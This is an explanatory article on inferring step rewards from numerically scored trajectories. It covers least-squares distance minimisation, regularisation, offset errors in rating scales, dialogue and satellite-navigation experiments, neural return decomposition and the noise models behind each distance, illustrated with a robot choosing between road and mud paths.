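# Learning rewards from scored trajectories: distance minimisation and probabilistic models

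## The problem of inferring a reward from scores

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns behaviour by trying to collect as much reward as it can. Writing a reward function by hand is hard. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable one would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic. Learning from scored trajectories is one alternative. A person watches complete stretches of behaviour and gives each one a numerical score, and an algorithm infers rewards for the individual steps that would explain those scores. The agent then trains on the inferred rewards.

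The main reason to score a whole trajectory rather than each step is that people won't score each step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) give the example of a self-driving car, where a human would have to assign a real number to every action in every situation. The human might refuse, or take too long. Asking for one score per run also avoids changing users' opinions through the questioning itself. Efroni et al. point out that users who have to rate every screen of an interface may lose patience and come to dislike the interface.

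The drawback of scoring whole trajectories is that the total does not determine the reward for each step. If a drive of 200 steps scores 7, the 7 could be divided among the steps in infinitely many ways. Narrowing these down requires many trajectories that mix the same kinds of step in different proportions, and some assumption about how the rater turned the steps into a score.

### States, rewards and returns

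The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each state (some authors attach it to a state and an action together), and the return of a trajectory is the sum

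$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ all steps count equally; at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. For a language model, one prompt with one answer is a trajectory of a single step, so the return is just the reward and there is nothing to divide up, although the question of how the rater arrived at the score remains.

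Much of the work on scored trajectories assumes a reward that is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, $\phi(s)$ is the list of all the features of $s$, and $w$ is a list of weights, one per feature, so that $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \psi(\tau).$$

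The vector $\psi(\tau)$ holds the feature totals of the trajectory. The same weights turn these totals into a return and a single state's features into a reward, so estimating the weights from whole trajectories also gives the reward at each step. Most of the methods rely on this relationship.

The running example is a robot that crosses a field, where each step is either on road or in mud. The rater values a road step at +2 and a mud step at −3, with no discounting, and the algorithm has to infer these values.

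| Path | Road steps | Mud steps | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rater scores A, B and C. Later the robot must choose between P and Q, which nobody has scored, and it ought to choose Q. (This is a shrunken version of an experiment by Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, who cut a satellite image into 1,350 squares and set road at 10 and trees at −10.)

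If the rater reported returns exactly, finding the weights would take only simple algebra. Path A gives $3w_{road} = 6$, so road is worth 2, and path B gives $w_{road} + w_{mud} = -1$, so mud is worth −3. Path C has twice as many steps of each kind as B, so its return only provides a check. Without A, the other two paths would determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights. That sum is enough for the later decision between P and Q, because P is Q plus one road step and one mud step. The robot should prefer Q whenever the sum is negative.

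### Why the score cannot be the reward

Using each score as a reward at the trajectory's last step, without further inference, can erase the differences between trajectories. Suppose that A, B and C all end at the same gate, with scores of 6, −1 and −2. A reward function has to attach one number to the gate. If that number is the average, 1, every path to the gate has a return of 1, and the robot has no reason to avoid mud. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) reject this shortcut on similar grounds in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Very different trajectories can finish on the same state, so a score has to count as the value of the whole trajectory.

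A more careful version gives each recorded trajectory its score as a reward at its last step and lets the learning algorithm spread the credit backwards. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, tried this on 600 simulated conversations with a restaurant-information system. A formula scored each conversation, mainly by how many of the user's requirements the system had filled in correctly. They trained one policy on end-of-dialogue rewards and two on rewards spread over the steps, one found by distance minimisation and the other built from estimates of how good each state was. In 200 new conversations per policy, the policy trained on end-of-dialogue rewards had the lowest mean score, 0.007, against 0.062 for distance minimisation and 0.13 for the state estimates. The 95% intervals were about ±0.1, so the gap between end-of-dialogue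 rewards and distance minimisation could easily be chance, and even the larger gap is only suggestive. The ranking stayed the same when they trained on 2,300 conversations.

Language models trained on reasoning problems often receive all their reward at the end. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a single number for the full trajectory, which typically depends on whether the final answer is correct. It notes that this number gives no direct information about which intermediate steps helped. The arrangement is workable because a program can check every new answer. When people do the scoring, they can't keep up with an agent that constantly produces new trajectories, so the reward has to be a function that also covers behaviour nobody has scored.

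Learning from totals alone is less difficult than many people assumed, according to Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They prove that learning from totals (outcome supervision) is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards (process supervision), up to factors polynomial in the length of the trajectory, provided that the data cover the states and actions that the new policy will visit. However, their main theorem assumes that the recorded number is the exact sum of the true rewards, which is not true of human scores.

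### Judging and demonstrating

Inverse reinforcement learning, the better-known way to learn a reward from a person, infers it from demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to specify, such as walking or driving. The demonstrator must either perform well or make the kinds of mistakes that the method allows for; the version that Gleave and Toyer present treats poor actions as random mistakes. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them lead to different behaviour in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

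A person can score a trajectory without being able to do the task. Burchfiel and colleagues set out what changes when an algorithm learns from scores instead of demonstrations. It assumes near-optimal scoring rather than near-optimal performance. It no longer needs a model of how the demonstrator's actions change the world, because it doesn't have to explain why the demonstrator acted as they did. It also plans only once, after it has found the reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning typically has to solve the planning problem to find the reward. Bad trajectories become useful too, since a scored walk through mud helps the algorithm learn how much to penalise mud, and an expert can score the logs of a system already in use.

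Good demonstrations are hard to get for some tasks. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, observe that having a human expert stand in for a telephone dialogue system is expensive, and that no expert could show by example which of two speech styles is better, because the difference only appears statistically, over many calls.

But scoring places a new demand on the rater, whose score must approximate the sum of their hidden step rewards. Burchfiel and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that inverse reinforcement learning makes a matching assumption, that the demonstrator maximises such a sum. That reply seems a bit generous to scoring. To act well, a person mostly has to rank the available options correctly, whereas a usable score must also reflect how much better one option is than another. Kaufmann and colleagues raise the related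 worry that a judgement on a single item has no built-in reference point, so the human must stay consistent from one item to the next.

### Two families of method, and what a rater model contains

Distance minimisation chooses the reward whose predicted returns lie closest to the scores. With $v_i$ for the score of trajectory $\tau_i$, the usual form is least squares,

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i \big(v_i - w \cdot \psi(\tau_i)\big)^2,$$

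which is ordinary linear regression of scores on feature totals. El Asri and colleagues introduced it for dialogue systems in 2012, and Burchfiel and colleagues later studied it for navigation. The user of the method does not have to describe the rater, beyond supposing that a score is roughly a return.

A probabilistic model specifies a distribution $p(y \mid G(\tau))$ over the rater's response $y$ given the return $G(\tau)$. The algorithm then typically picks the weights that make the observed responses most probable (maximum likelihood). The response may be a number, a category such as three stars, or a choice between two trajectories. For such choices, the standard option is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in returns. Kaufmann and colleagues give the general recipe behind many models of choice, in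 which each option has a hidden utility, the person perceives that utility with a random error, and the person picks the option that then looks best. An extra coefficient can express how reliable the person is.

Any account of a rater, explicit or not, has three parts. For a numerical score,

$$v = g(u(\tau)) + \varepsilon.$$

- The quantity judged, $u(\tau)$, is whatever the rater is reacting to. It may be the return, but it could also be the ending or the worst moment.
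- The link, $g$, is the function that turns this quantity into a score before any noise. It might leave the return as it is, stretch it, flatten out at the extremes, or cut it into five stars.
- The noise, $\varepsilon$, is what would differ if the rater scored the same trajectory again on another day.

In their 2016 analysis, El Asri and colleagues assume that the rater judges the discounted return, that the link changes nothing, and that the noise averages to zero. Errors in these three parts have different effects. Zero-mean noise averages out as scores accumulate. A rater who halves everything would score A, B and C at 3, −0.5 and −1, and least squares would return weights of 1 and −1.5, which still send the robot along Q. A rater who marks each path by its worst step would give 2, −3 and −3. Least squares would then return about 0.67 for road and −2.47 for mud, which are not a rescaling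 of the true weights, and scoring the same three paths in the same way again would not change them.

The parts are easy to confuse. Burchfiel and colleagues treat inconsistency, judging bias and the rounding of scores to a fixed scale as noise, but under the definitions above, rounding belongs to the link, and a steady bias doesn't average out. The quantity judged can also cause problems. El Asri and colleagues noticed in 2012 that people's evaluations of a dialogue often depend heavily on its length. One of their algorithms estimates the value of each state from the scores, and they corrected it for discounting because length would otherwise have counted twice, through the discount factor and within the score.

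### Four grades of recovery

Whether an algorithm has succeeded depends on what the learned reward will be used for. Even unlimited data from a given source can leave the reward partly undetermined, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares this ambiguity with what a given use can tolerate. For the methods here, it is enough to distinguish four levels of precision in the recovered reward.

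Recovering the exact reward means learning a function that gives every step the same number as the true one, which in the field example is 2 for road and −3 for mud. Even error-free scores of whole trajectories can't guarantee this in general. Skalse and colleagues show that reward can shift from one step to another along a path without changing the exact returns, and that steps no trajectory can reach can have any reward. In the field example, restricting the reward to two features rules out these alternatives.

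**The reward up to harmless changes.** One harmless change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory these additions cancel in pairs, except at the two ends. If $\Phi$ is zero at terminal states, every complete trajectory from a given start shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so no choice between policies changes. Adding a constant to every step can change the choice, because paths differ in length. Adding 1 to both weights makes them 3 and −2. Path P then returns 4 and Q returns 3, so the robot takes P, through the mud.

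A reward that gives **the same ordering of trajectories** as the true reward ranks any two trajectories correctly, but the gaps between them may differ. If the five paths in the table are the only ones in the field, weights of 2 and −5 put them in the right order (A, Q, P, B, C). But suppose the robot can choose between Q and a track that leads to A or B on a coin toss. The true expected returns are 2 for Q and 2.5 for the track. Under these weights the track is worth only 1.5, so the robot wrongly chooses Q. This is why Skalse and colleagues find noiseless comparisons insufficient for computing an optimal policy when the environment involves chance.

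**The same best policy.** The learned reward leads to the right behaviour, which is often enough, even if it is wrong in other ways. Getting the ordering right guarantees this in a deterministic environment, but not always in a random one, as the coin toss shows. This grade is also the least likely to hold in a new environment. Weights of −1 and −1 correctly rank Q above P. If path A then opens up, they give A a value of −3 and Q a value of −1, so the robot rejects A, the best path in the field. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Such a learned reward can have the right optimal policy in the training environment and still be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the same actions.

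## Fitting rewards by minimising distance

Distance minimisation comes from work on telephone dialogue systems. In 2012 El Asri and colleagues had records of 740 calls to an automated service that books a technician's visit for people with landline trouble. Each caller had rated the call between −1 and 1, and the system needed a reward for each move within a call. An earlier proposal had relied on a judge who could say which of two policies was better, but numerical ratings made it possible to fit the reward directly.

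A year later the same three researchers tested the policies that such rewards produce. In 2016, two papers extended the method beyond dialogue. Burchfiel and colleagues called it DM-IRL, for distance minimisation inverse reinforcement learning, and El Asri and colleagues renamed it score-based inverse reinforcement learning. All of these papers use the same regression, but in the early dialogue papers each transition between two dialogue states had its own feature, while in the 2016 papers the features described single states.

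### The algorithm

The algorithm starts by computing the feature totals of every scored trajectory and stacking them in a matrix $M$, with one row per trajectory and one column per feature. The scores go into a vector $v$. For the three scored paths across the field, with road in the first column and mud in the second,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ -1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

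Least squares minimises $\|Mw - v\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

$$\hat{w} = (M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top v = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 13 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These are the true weights. The last stage uses them as ordinary step rewards and computes the best policy for them with any planning or reinforcement learning algorithm.

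The user has to supply the discount factor, because it is used to build $M$ before the fit and the regression does not estimate it. Suppose the rater counts every step equally, but the user builds $M$ with a discount of 0.9. A mud patch ten steps into a path then counts about a third as much in the matrix as it did in the score, and the regression adjusts the fitted weights to compensate.

The user also chooses how to measure distance. Burchfiel and colleagues suggest the squared error for noisy scores and the largest single error (the ∞-norm) for deterministic problems. For example, suppose ten people score path A, and nine give it 6 but one gives it 0 by mistake. Least squares fits the mean, 5.4, which puts road at 1.8, while minimising the largest error fits the midpoint between the extremes, 3, which puts road at 1. Burchfiel and colleagues used squared error in their experiments because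 it takes less computation and handles outliers better, although their theoretical guarantee uses the largest error.

### Too few independent trajectories

The closed form requires $M^\top M$ to be invertible, so there must be at least as many linearly independent trajectories as features. Having as many scores as features does not guarantee this. For example, paths B and C alone give two scores but determine only the sum of the two weights.

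This happened in the first application. Every transition in the telephone system occurred at least once in the 740 calls, but the matrix still had no inverse. One module always returned the call to the module it came from, so the outward and return transitions always appeared together and no set of ratings could separate their rewards. El Asri and colleagues count this as a side benefit, because such dependencies reveal quirks in the system's design.

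Their remedy was Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights and so favours small, evenly spread ones. With only B and C scored, a very light penalty gives about −0.5 for both road and mud. These weights reproduce both scores but value path A at −1.5, below B. That ranking comes from the penalty, since the scores contain no information about it.

Burchfiel and colleagues wanted to start from a large pool of candidate features without knowing which ones mattered. They used LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights:

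$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|Mw - v\|_2 + \lambda \|w\|_1.$$

This penalty tends to set most weights to exactly zero, so the learned reward depends on only a few features. LASSO therefore works well if the true reward also depends on only a few. It is less helpful when two features always occur together in the scored trajectories, as road and mud do in B and C, because the data then provide no basis for choosing which one to keep. The choice matters only when the agent reaches a place that has one feature without the other.

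### A rater whose zero is in the wrong place

The linear model also assumes, less obviously, that an empty trajectory would score zero. Most rating scales don't fit this assumption. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, even the worst trajectory gets a positive score.

Suppose the rater adds 5 to every score in the field, which makes them 11, 4 and 3. Least squares without an intercept now gives about 3.67 for road and −1.67 for mud.

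| Path | True return | Score given | Fitted return, no intercept | Fitted return, with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| P | 1 | not scored | 5.67 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | not scored | 3.67 | 2 |

The fitted reward ranks C above B, and the robot now takes path P, through the mud. The regression can only fit the five extra points by raising the value of each step, which favours paths with more steps.

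Fitting an intercept fixes this problem. The model becomes $v_i = b + w \cdot \psi(\tau_i)$, where the constant $b$ is fitted by adding a column of ones to $M$. The three scores then give $b = 5$ and weights of 2 and −3, and the planner uses only the weights. The intercept adds an unknown, so path C, previously only a check, is now necessary. A feature that occurs exactly once in every trajectory, such as a starting state that all trajectories share and never revisit, has the same effect as the column of ones. None of the dialogue or navigation papers above includes an explicit intercept in its regression.

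When all trajectories have the same length, the offset doesn't change how the learned reward ranks them. An extra $b$ on a trajectory of $T$ undiscounted steps is the same as an extra $b/T$ on each step, so the regression can fit the offset by adding $b/T$ to each step's reward. Suppose three paths of three steps each have 3, 2 and 1 steps on road and the rest in mud. Their true returns are 6, 1 and −4, and the rater reports 11, 6 and 1. Least squares gives weights of 3.67 for road and −1.33 for mud, both 1.67 too high. Every three-step path is then overvalued by 5, so no choice between three-step paths changes. The same holds with discounting, because the discount weights also have the same sum for every trajectory.

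However, the paths the robot later chooses between must also have equal lengths. If it trains on three-step paths and then has to choose between P and Q, the inflated weights again send it through the mud. An intercept can't help here, because the column of ones is the sum of the road and mud columns divided by three. Scores for trajectories of a single length contain no information about where zero lies on the scoring scale.

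The same problem arises with rewards learned from comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and that when tasks vary in length, this constant can make ending the task desirable or undesirable. One common solution it mentions is to force every task to a fixed length. Another is to let finished episodes continue forever in a final state with zero reward, which determines the constant.

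The effect on behaviour can be drastic. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. Agents given only positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task. In environments where an episode could end without success, agents tended to end episodes early if rewards were always negative. *ProRL* (2026) studies systems that recommend a sequence of items. Positive step rewards quickly drove the model to the maximum path length of about 10. Subtracting a hand-picked constant worked only in a very narrow range of values, while subtracting an estimate of the average step reward gave paths of 3 or 4 items.

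### Experiments with dialogue systems

El Asri and colleagues fitted the reward on 540 of the telephone calls from 2012 and predicted the ratings of the other 200. Distance minimisation had an average absolute error of 0.29 on the scale from −1 to 1. The other algorithm, which they call reward shaping, uses the scores to estimate how good each state is and then rewards moves to better states. Its error was 0.31. When a formula based on task completion, time-outs, speech-recognition failures and call length replaced the callers' ratings, the errors fell to 0.07 for distance minimisation and 0.03 for reward shaping. So most of the error on the real ratings probably came from the callers' reasons for them, which the system could not fully detect.

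El Asri and colleagues identified one such reason. Some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned, and rated the call badly. The system ended these calls in the same state as successful ones, so the fitted reward for that state was a compromise, overrating the failures and underrating the successes. No choice of norm can fix this, because the features do not distinguish the two kinds of call. In *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin addressed this problem with a method that uses exact knowledge of task completion in the scored dialogues, which a running system cannot compute.

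The 2013 experiment with a restaurant-information system scored conversations with a formula instead of human ratings. The formula added 0.25 for each correct slot (location, price range or type of food) and subtracted 3 for each empty slot, 0.75 for each wrong one and 0.015 for each turn. El Asri and colleagues fitted rewards on 600 conversations from a policy that acted at random, and compared predicted returns with scores on the remaining 1,700. Distance minimisation had a higher rank correlation than reward shaping (0.84 against 0.81), but its policy scored lower in new conversations.

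The policy from reward shaping confirmed all three slots and took 11.6 turns on average, while the policy from distance minimisation confirmed none and took 7.7. If every filled slot was either right or wrong, the formula implies about 0.45 wrong slots per conversation for the first policy and 0.57 for the second. Even if the gap in scores is partly chance, the contrast illustrates that predicting scores well on randomly generated behaviour is a different task from finding the best behaviour, which may be rare in such data.

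### Navigation over satellite images

Burchfiel and colleagues simulated the rater so that they could control the noise in the scores. They assigned rewards by hand to the squares of a satellite image, computed the true return of each trajectory and then added noise to it. Five features, estimated from pixel colours, gave the shares of road, grass, dirt, shrub and tree in each square. The trajectories came from an agent that started at a random square and moved at random.

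They judged each learned reward by dividing the true value of the policy it produced by the value of the best policy. To keep this ratio between 0 and 1, they first raised all rewards so that the lowest was zero, which makes the results look better. After the shift, a tree square is worth 0, a dirt square 10 and a road square 20, so a policy that stayed on dirt forever would get half the value of one that stayed on road.

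With 30 trajectories and scores rounded to 5 evenly spaced levels, the mean ratio was above 0.8. In another test, each score was changed by a random percentage. Even when the change could be up to 100% in either direction, 9 trajectories were enough for a policy almost 0.8 times as good as the best one. This is impressive for so few scores, but the noise had zero mean, which is the kind regression handles best.

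A much harder test used the same terrain with about 63,000 features from general-purpose image descriptors (edge filters, colour histograms and summaries of the whole scene). With at most 30 scores, ordinary least squares would have had infinitely many perfect solutions. LASSO, with $\lambda$ set by hand to 0.001, reached a ratio above 0.88 from 30 exact scores. Results stayed good when noise changed the scores by up to about 12%, but were noticeably worse at higher noise levels.

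Finally, Burchfiel and colleagues tested whether the reward would transfer from the left half of the image to the right. Three simulated demonstrators produced trajectories on the left half. One got permanently stuck among trees, another had a 50% chance of escaping from them at each attempt, and the last moved in a random direction on half its steps. All three followed the best policy only 75% of the time and otherwise turned 90 degrees away from it. The learner, which moved reliably, then navigated the right half using a reward fitted to the 63,000 features. Burchfiel and colleagues report that it performed well after a reasonable number of trajectories, which supports the claim that scored trajectories can come from demonstrators whose bodies differ from the learner's. However, the scores were still simulated as the true return plus noise, so none of these tests shows what happens when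 people judge something other than the return.

### Scores against demonstrations

Burchfiel and colleagues thought a fair comparison with demonstration-based methods was impossible. El Asri and colleagues attempted one in 2016 by varying the quality of the trajectories. They generated random decision problems with 100 states, 5 actions per state and 10 possible next states per action. Each state had a random reward between 0 and 1 and, in effect, its own feature. The discount factor was 0.9, so returns lay between 0 and 10. A simulated rater scored each trajectory by adding noise to its return and rounding the result to a whole number.

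The learned policy's error fell towards zero as the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. The trajectories came from a random policy and averaged about 100 steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, a tenth of the scale, reduced performance only slightly. As the standard deviation rose towards 5, performance got worse and varied more from one problem to the next.

In the comparison, the demonstrator acted optimally in some states and randomly in the rest. Two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, Projection and SCIRL, received only the trajectories. Projection is designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals, while SCIRL treats the demonstrator's choices as a classification problem. The score-based method received the same trajectories with scores. The table gives the share of states in which the demonstrator had to act optimally for Projection and SCIRL each to match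 the score-based method.

| Trajectories | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 60% | about 40% |
| 500 | about 80% | about 55% |

The scores helped below these levels, but above them the demonstrations alone did better. With more data, the scores helped up to a higher level, because additional trajectories average out noise in the scores but don't correct a demonstrator's repeated mistakes. These percentages depend on the simulated rater being unbiased, and they don't account for the effort of giving 300 or 500 scores.

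### Appointments with a machine

In the last experiment in the 2016 paper, users held 1,734 dialogues with a system that negotiated appointments, and rated them from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues trained an ordinal logistic model, which treats ratings as ordered categories, to predict these ratings from the number of turns, the number of speech-recognition failures, the average recognition confidence and task completion. They then scored simulated dialogues with the model and used least squares to fit step rewards to those scores, rather than directly to the users' ratings. The experiment therefore already combined the two families of method, using a probabilistic model to produce the scores and distance minimisation to divide them among the steps.

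The baseline was a handcrafted policy that accepted any slot the system valued at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 15 turns accepted whatever was on offer. Each learned policy is an average over 100 runs.

| Policy | Predicted score | Turns | Recognition failures | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
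| Learned from 1,000 dialogues | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The predicted score rose by 0.18 points while task completion fell by a tenth. Task completion here means the value of the chosen slot to the user plus half its value to the system, so 0.88 isn't a success rate. El Asri and colleagues describe the outcome as a better compromise between length and completion. This is true according to the ordinal model, but that model supplied both the training scores and the test scores, and no user rated a dialogue with the new policy. If the model gave slightly too much weight to short dialogues, the policy would have exploited that error and the predicted score would still have risen.

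### Neural-network rewards

Nothing in the squared error requires a linear reward. A neural network $R_\theta$ can assign a number to each state and action, and training can adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(v_i - \sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2.$$

Efroni and colleagues analyse the simplest version, in which every state-action pair has its own reward and the feature totals are visit counts. In deep reinforcement learning, the approach is called return decomposition. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes it as a popular method but proposes using a likelihood instead. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that learning from one label per trajectory, rather than from step rewards, introduces one extra, unavoidable factor of the trajectory's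 length into the final policy's error.

The network version makes the shortage of independent trajectories much worse. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that there are far fewer scores than steps, so a network can fit every score with step rewards that are useless for guiding behaviour. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because the network must evaluate every step of a trajectory to predict its score. They propose drawing $K$ of the $T$ steps at random, adding up their predicted rewards, multiplying by $T/K$, and comparing the result with the score.

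This estimate of the total is right on average, but it varies with the steps drawn, and that variation adds to the squared error. Ren and colleagues prove that the new loss equals the old one plus a penalty on the variance of the rewards within each trajectory. The penalty vanishes at $K = T$. At $K = 1$ it is so strong that, for trajectories of equal length, each step receives the average score per step of the trajectories that contain it. Ren and colleagues found the penalty crucial to performance on simulated robot-control tasks, where the environment supplied the totals.

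The penalty also assumes that one step is worth about as much as the next. In the field example, the true weights fit path B perfectly, but estimating B's total from a single random step gives either 4 or −6. The actual score is −1, so the squared error is 25 in both cases. Minimising the $K = 1$ loss over the three exactly scored paths gives weights of about 0.68 for road and −0.5 for mud, and with these the robot takes P. Smoothing suits tasks such as running, where steps are worth about the same, but it seems a poor choice where a few steps decide the outcome.

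Fitting human ratings also requires choosing a numerical target for each rating. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, compute the targets with a logarithm, which compresses the upper end of the scale. They train the network on the squared error to these targets together with a loss for predicting the rating category, and learn the balance between the two losses during training. They tested this on six simulated control tasks, with 2,000 synthetic ratings per task and between 2 and 6 rating levels. The combination beat either loss alone in most settings. However, they chose the logarithm by hand, and synthetic ratings can't show whether human raters use anything like it.

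In 2012, El Asri and colleagues already doubted that numerical closeness was the right target, and suggested that a distance that preserved the ranking of the dialogues might work better. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take a similar approach in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They draw one trajectory from each rating level, rank the trajectories by predicted return with a smooth version of sorting, and minimise the squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. Adding 5 to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the offset that sent the robot through the mud has no effect. Any reward that ranks B above C must give road and mud a negative sum, and the robot then prefers Q to P. But the ranks don't determine how negative the sum is, and the robot would need to know that for a gamble such as the coin-toss track.

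## Probability models of a numerical score

A user of distance minimisation has to pick a distance, and each of the common ones gives the most probable fit under a particular assumption about the rater's errors. The assumption is a probability distribution for the noise $\varepsilon_i$ in

$$v_i = w \cdot \psi(\tau_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

With an explicit distribution, the user can change the model to make careless raters count for less, correct for lenient ones, or allow for a scale that stops at 10. The user can also estimate how uncertain the weights still are.

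### The noise behind each distance

Suppose the errors are independent and all have the same density $p$. Maximum likelihood then picks the weights that maximise

$$\ell(w) = \sum_i \log p\big(v_i - w \cdot \psi(\tau_i)\big).$$

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\log p(z)$ is a constant minus $z^2/2\sigma^2$, so maximising $\ell$ means minimising the sum of squared errors, whatever $\sigma$ is. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists this result with two others. Laplace noise has density $e^{-|z|/a}/2a$ and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its log density falls in proportion to $|z|$, so maximum likelihood minimises the sum of absolute errors. Uniform noise between $-a$ and $a$ makes all errors in that range equally likely and all others impossible, so every reward that fits all the scores to within $a$ maximises the likelihood.

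Rounding is roughly a case of this last kind, since Burchfiel and colleagues treat it as an error of at most half a rounding interval. If the rater rounds to the nearest multiple of 5, paths A, B and C score 5, 0 and 0. The rewards that fit these scores are those with a road weight between 0.83 and 2.5 and with road and mud weights that sum to between −1.25 and 1.25. They include the true weights, but also weights that send the robot along P.

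Minimising the largest error corresponds to assuming uniform noise on $[-a, a]$, where $a$ is also unknown. Lennon's *Problems from Boyd, Chapter 7* shows that the likelihood of $n$ scores is then $(1/2a)^n$, so the best fit is the one that allows the smallest $a$.

The choice matters most when a few scores are far from the rest. The table gives the fitted value of a road step for the earlier example of ten people scoring path A, with absolute error and a second set of scores added.

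| Distance | Noise model | Summary of the ten scores | Road, from nine 6s and one 0 | Road, from nine 7s and one −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Gaussian | mean | 1.8 | 2 |
| Absolute error | Laplace | median | 2 | 2.33 |
| Largest error | uniform, unknown width | midpoint of the extremes | 1 | 0.67 |

Penalties on the weights correspond to prior beliefs about them. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by a prior density. With Gaussian noise and a Laplace prior $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|w_k|}$ on each weight, the most probable weights minimise

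$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|Mw - v\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1,$$

which is LASSO. Park and Casella describe LASSO in this way, as the peak of a posterior distribution. (Burchfiel and colleagues leave the first norm unsquared, which gives the same solutions at other values of $\lambda$.) A Gaussian prior gives the Tikhonov penalty in the same way. For LASSO the equivalence is a bit thin, because it covers only the peak. A Laplace prior puts zero probability on any weight being exactly zero, so anyone who really held that prior would be certain that LASSO's sparse answer was wrong.

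### Least squares without Gaussian noise

It would be a mistake to conclude that least squares requires Gaussian noise. Substituting $v = Mw + \varepsilon$ into the closed form gives

$$\hat{w} = w + (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top \varepsilon,$$

so the estimate is right on average whenever the noise on each trajectory averages to zero. The noise can have any shape, and it can be larger on some trajectories than on others. A rater who gives path A a 7 nine times out of ten and a −3 otherwise is nothing like a Gaussian rater, but the mean is 6 and least squares finds the true value of road, as the last column of the table shows. The simulated noise of Burchfiel and colleagues, which was uniform and proportional to the score, met the condition too.

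The condition must hold for each trajectory separately. Suppose the rater always gives A one point too many and B one point too few. These errors sum to zero across the three paths, but least squares returns 2.33 for road and −3.53 for mud.

The same reasoning applies to neural-network rewards. Predicting each trajectory's mean score minimises expected squared error, and a sufficiently flexible network can represent those means. The Gaussian assumption adds an estimate of how precise the fitted weights are. If the assumption is false, the weights may still be fine while their error bars are wrong.

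### Scores of unequal reliability

When noise varies, least squares stays right on average but wastes information. Giving each Gaussian error its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$ turns maximum likelihood into weighted least squares, which minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\big(v_i - w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose a careful rater, with a standard deviation of 1, and a careless one, with a standard deviation of 2, both score path A. The plain average of their scores has a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the careful score's variance of 1. The weighted average, which gives the careful score four times as much weight, has a variance of 0.8.

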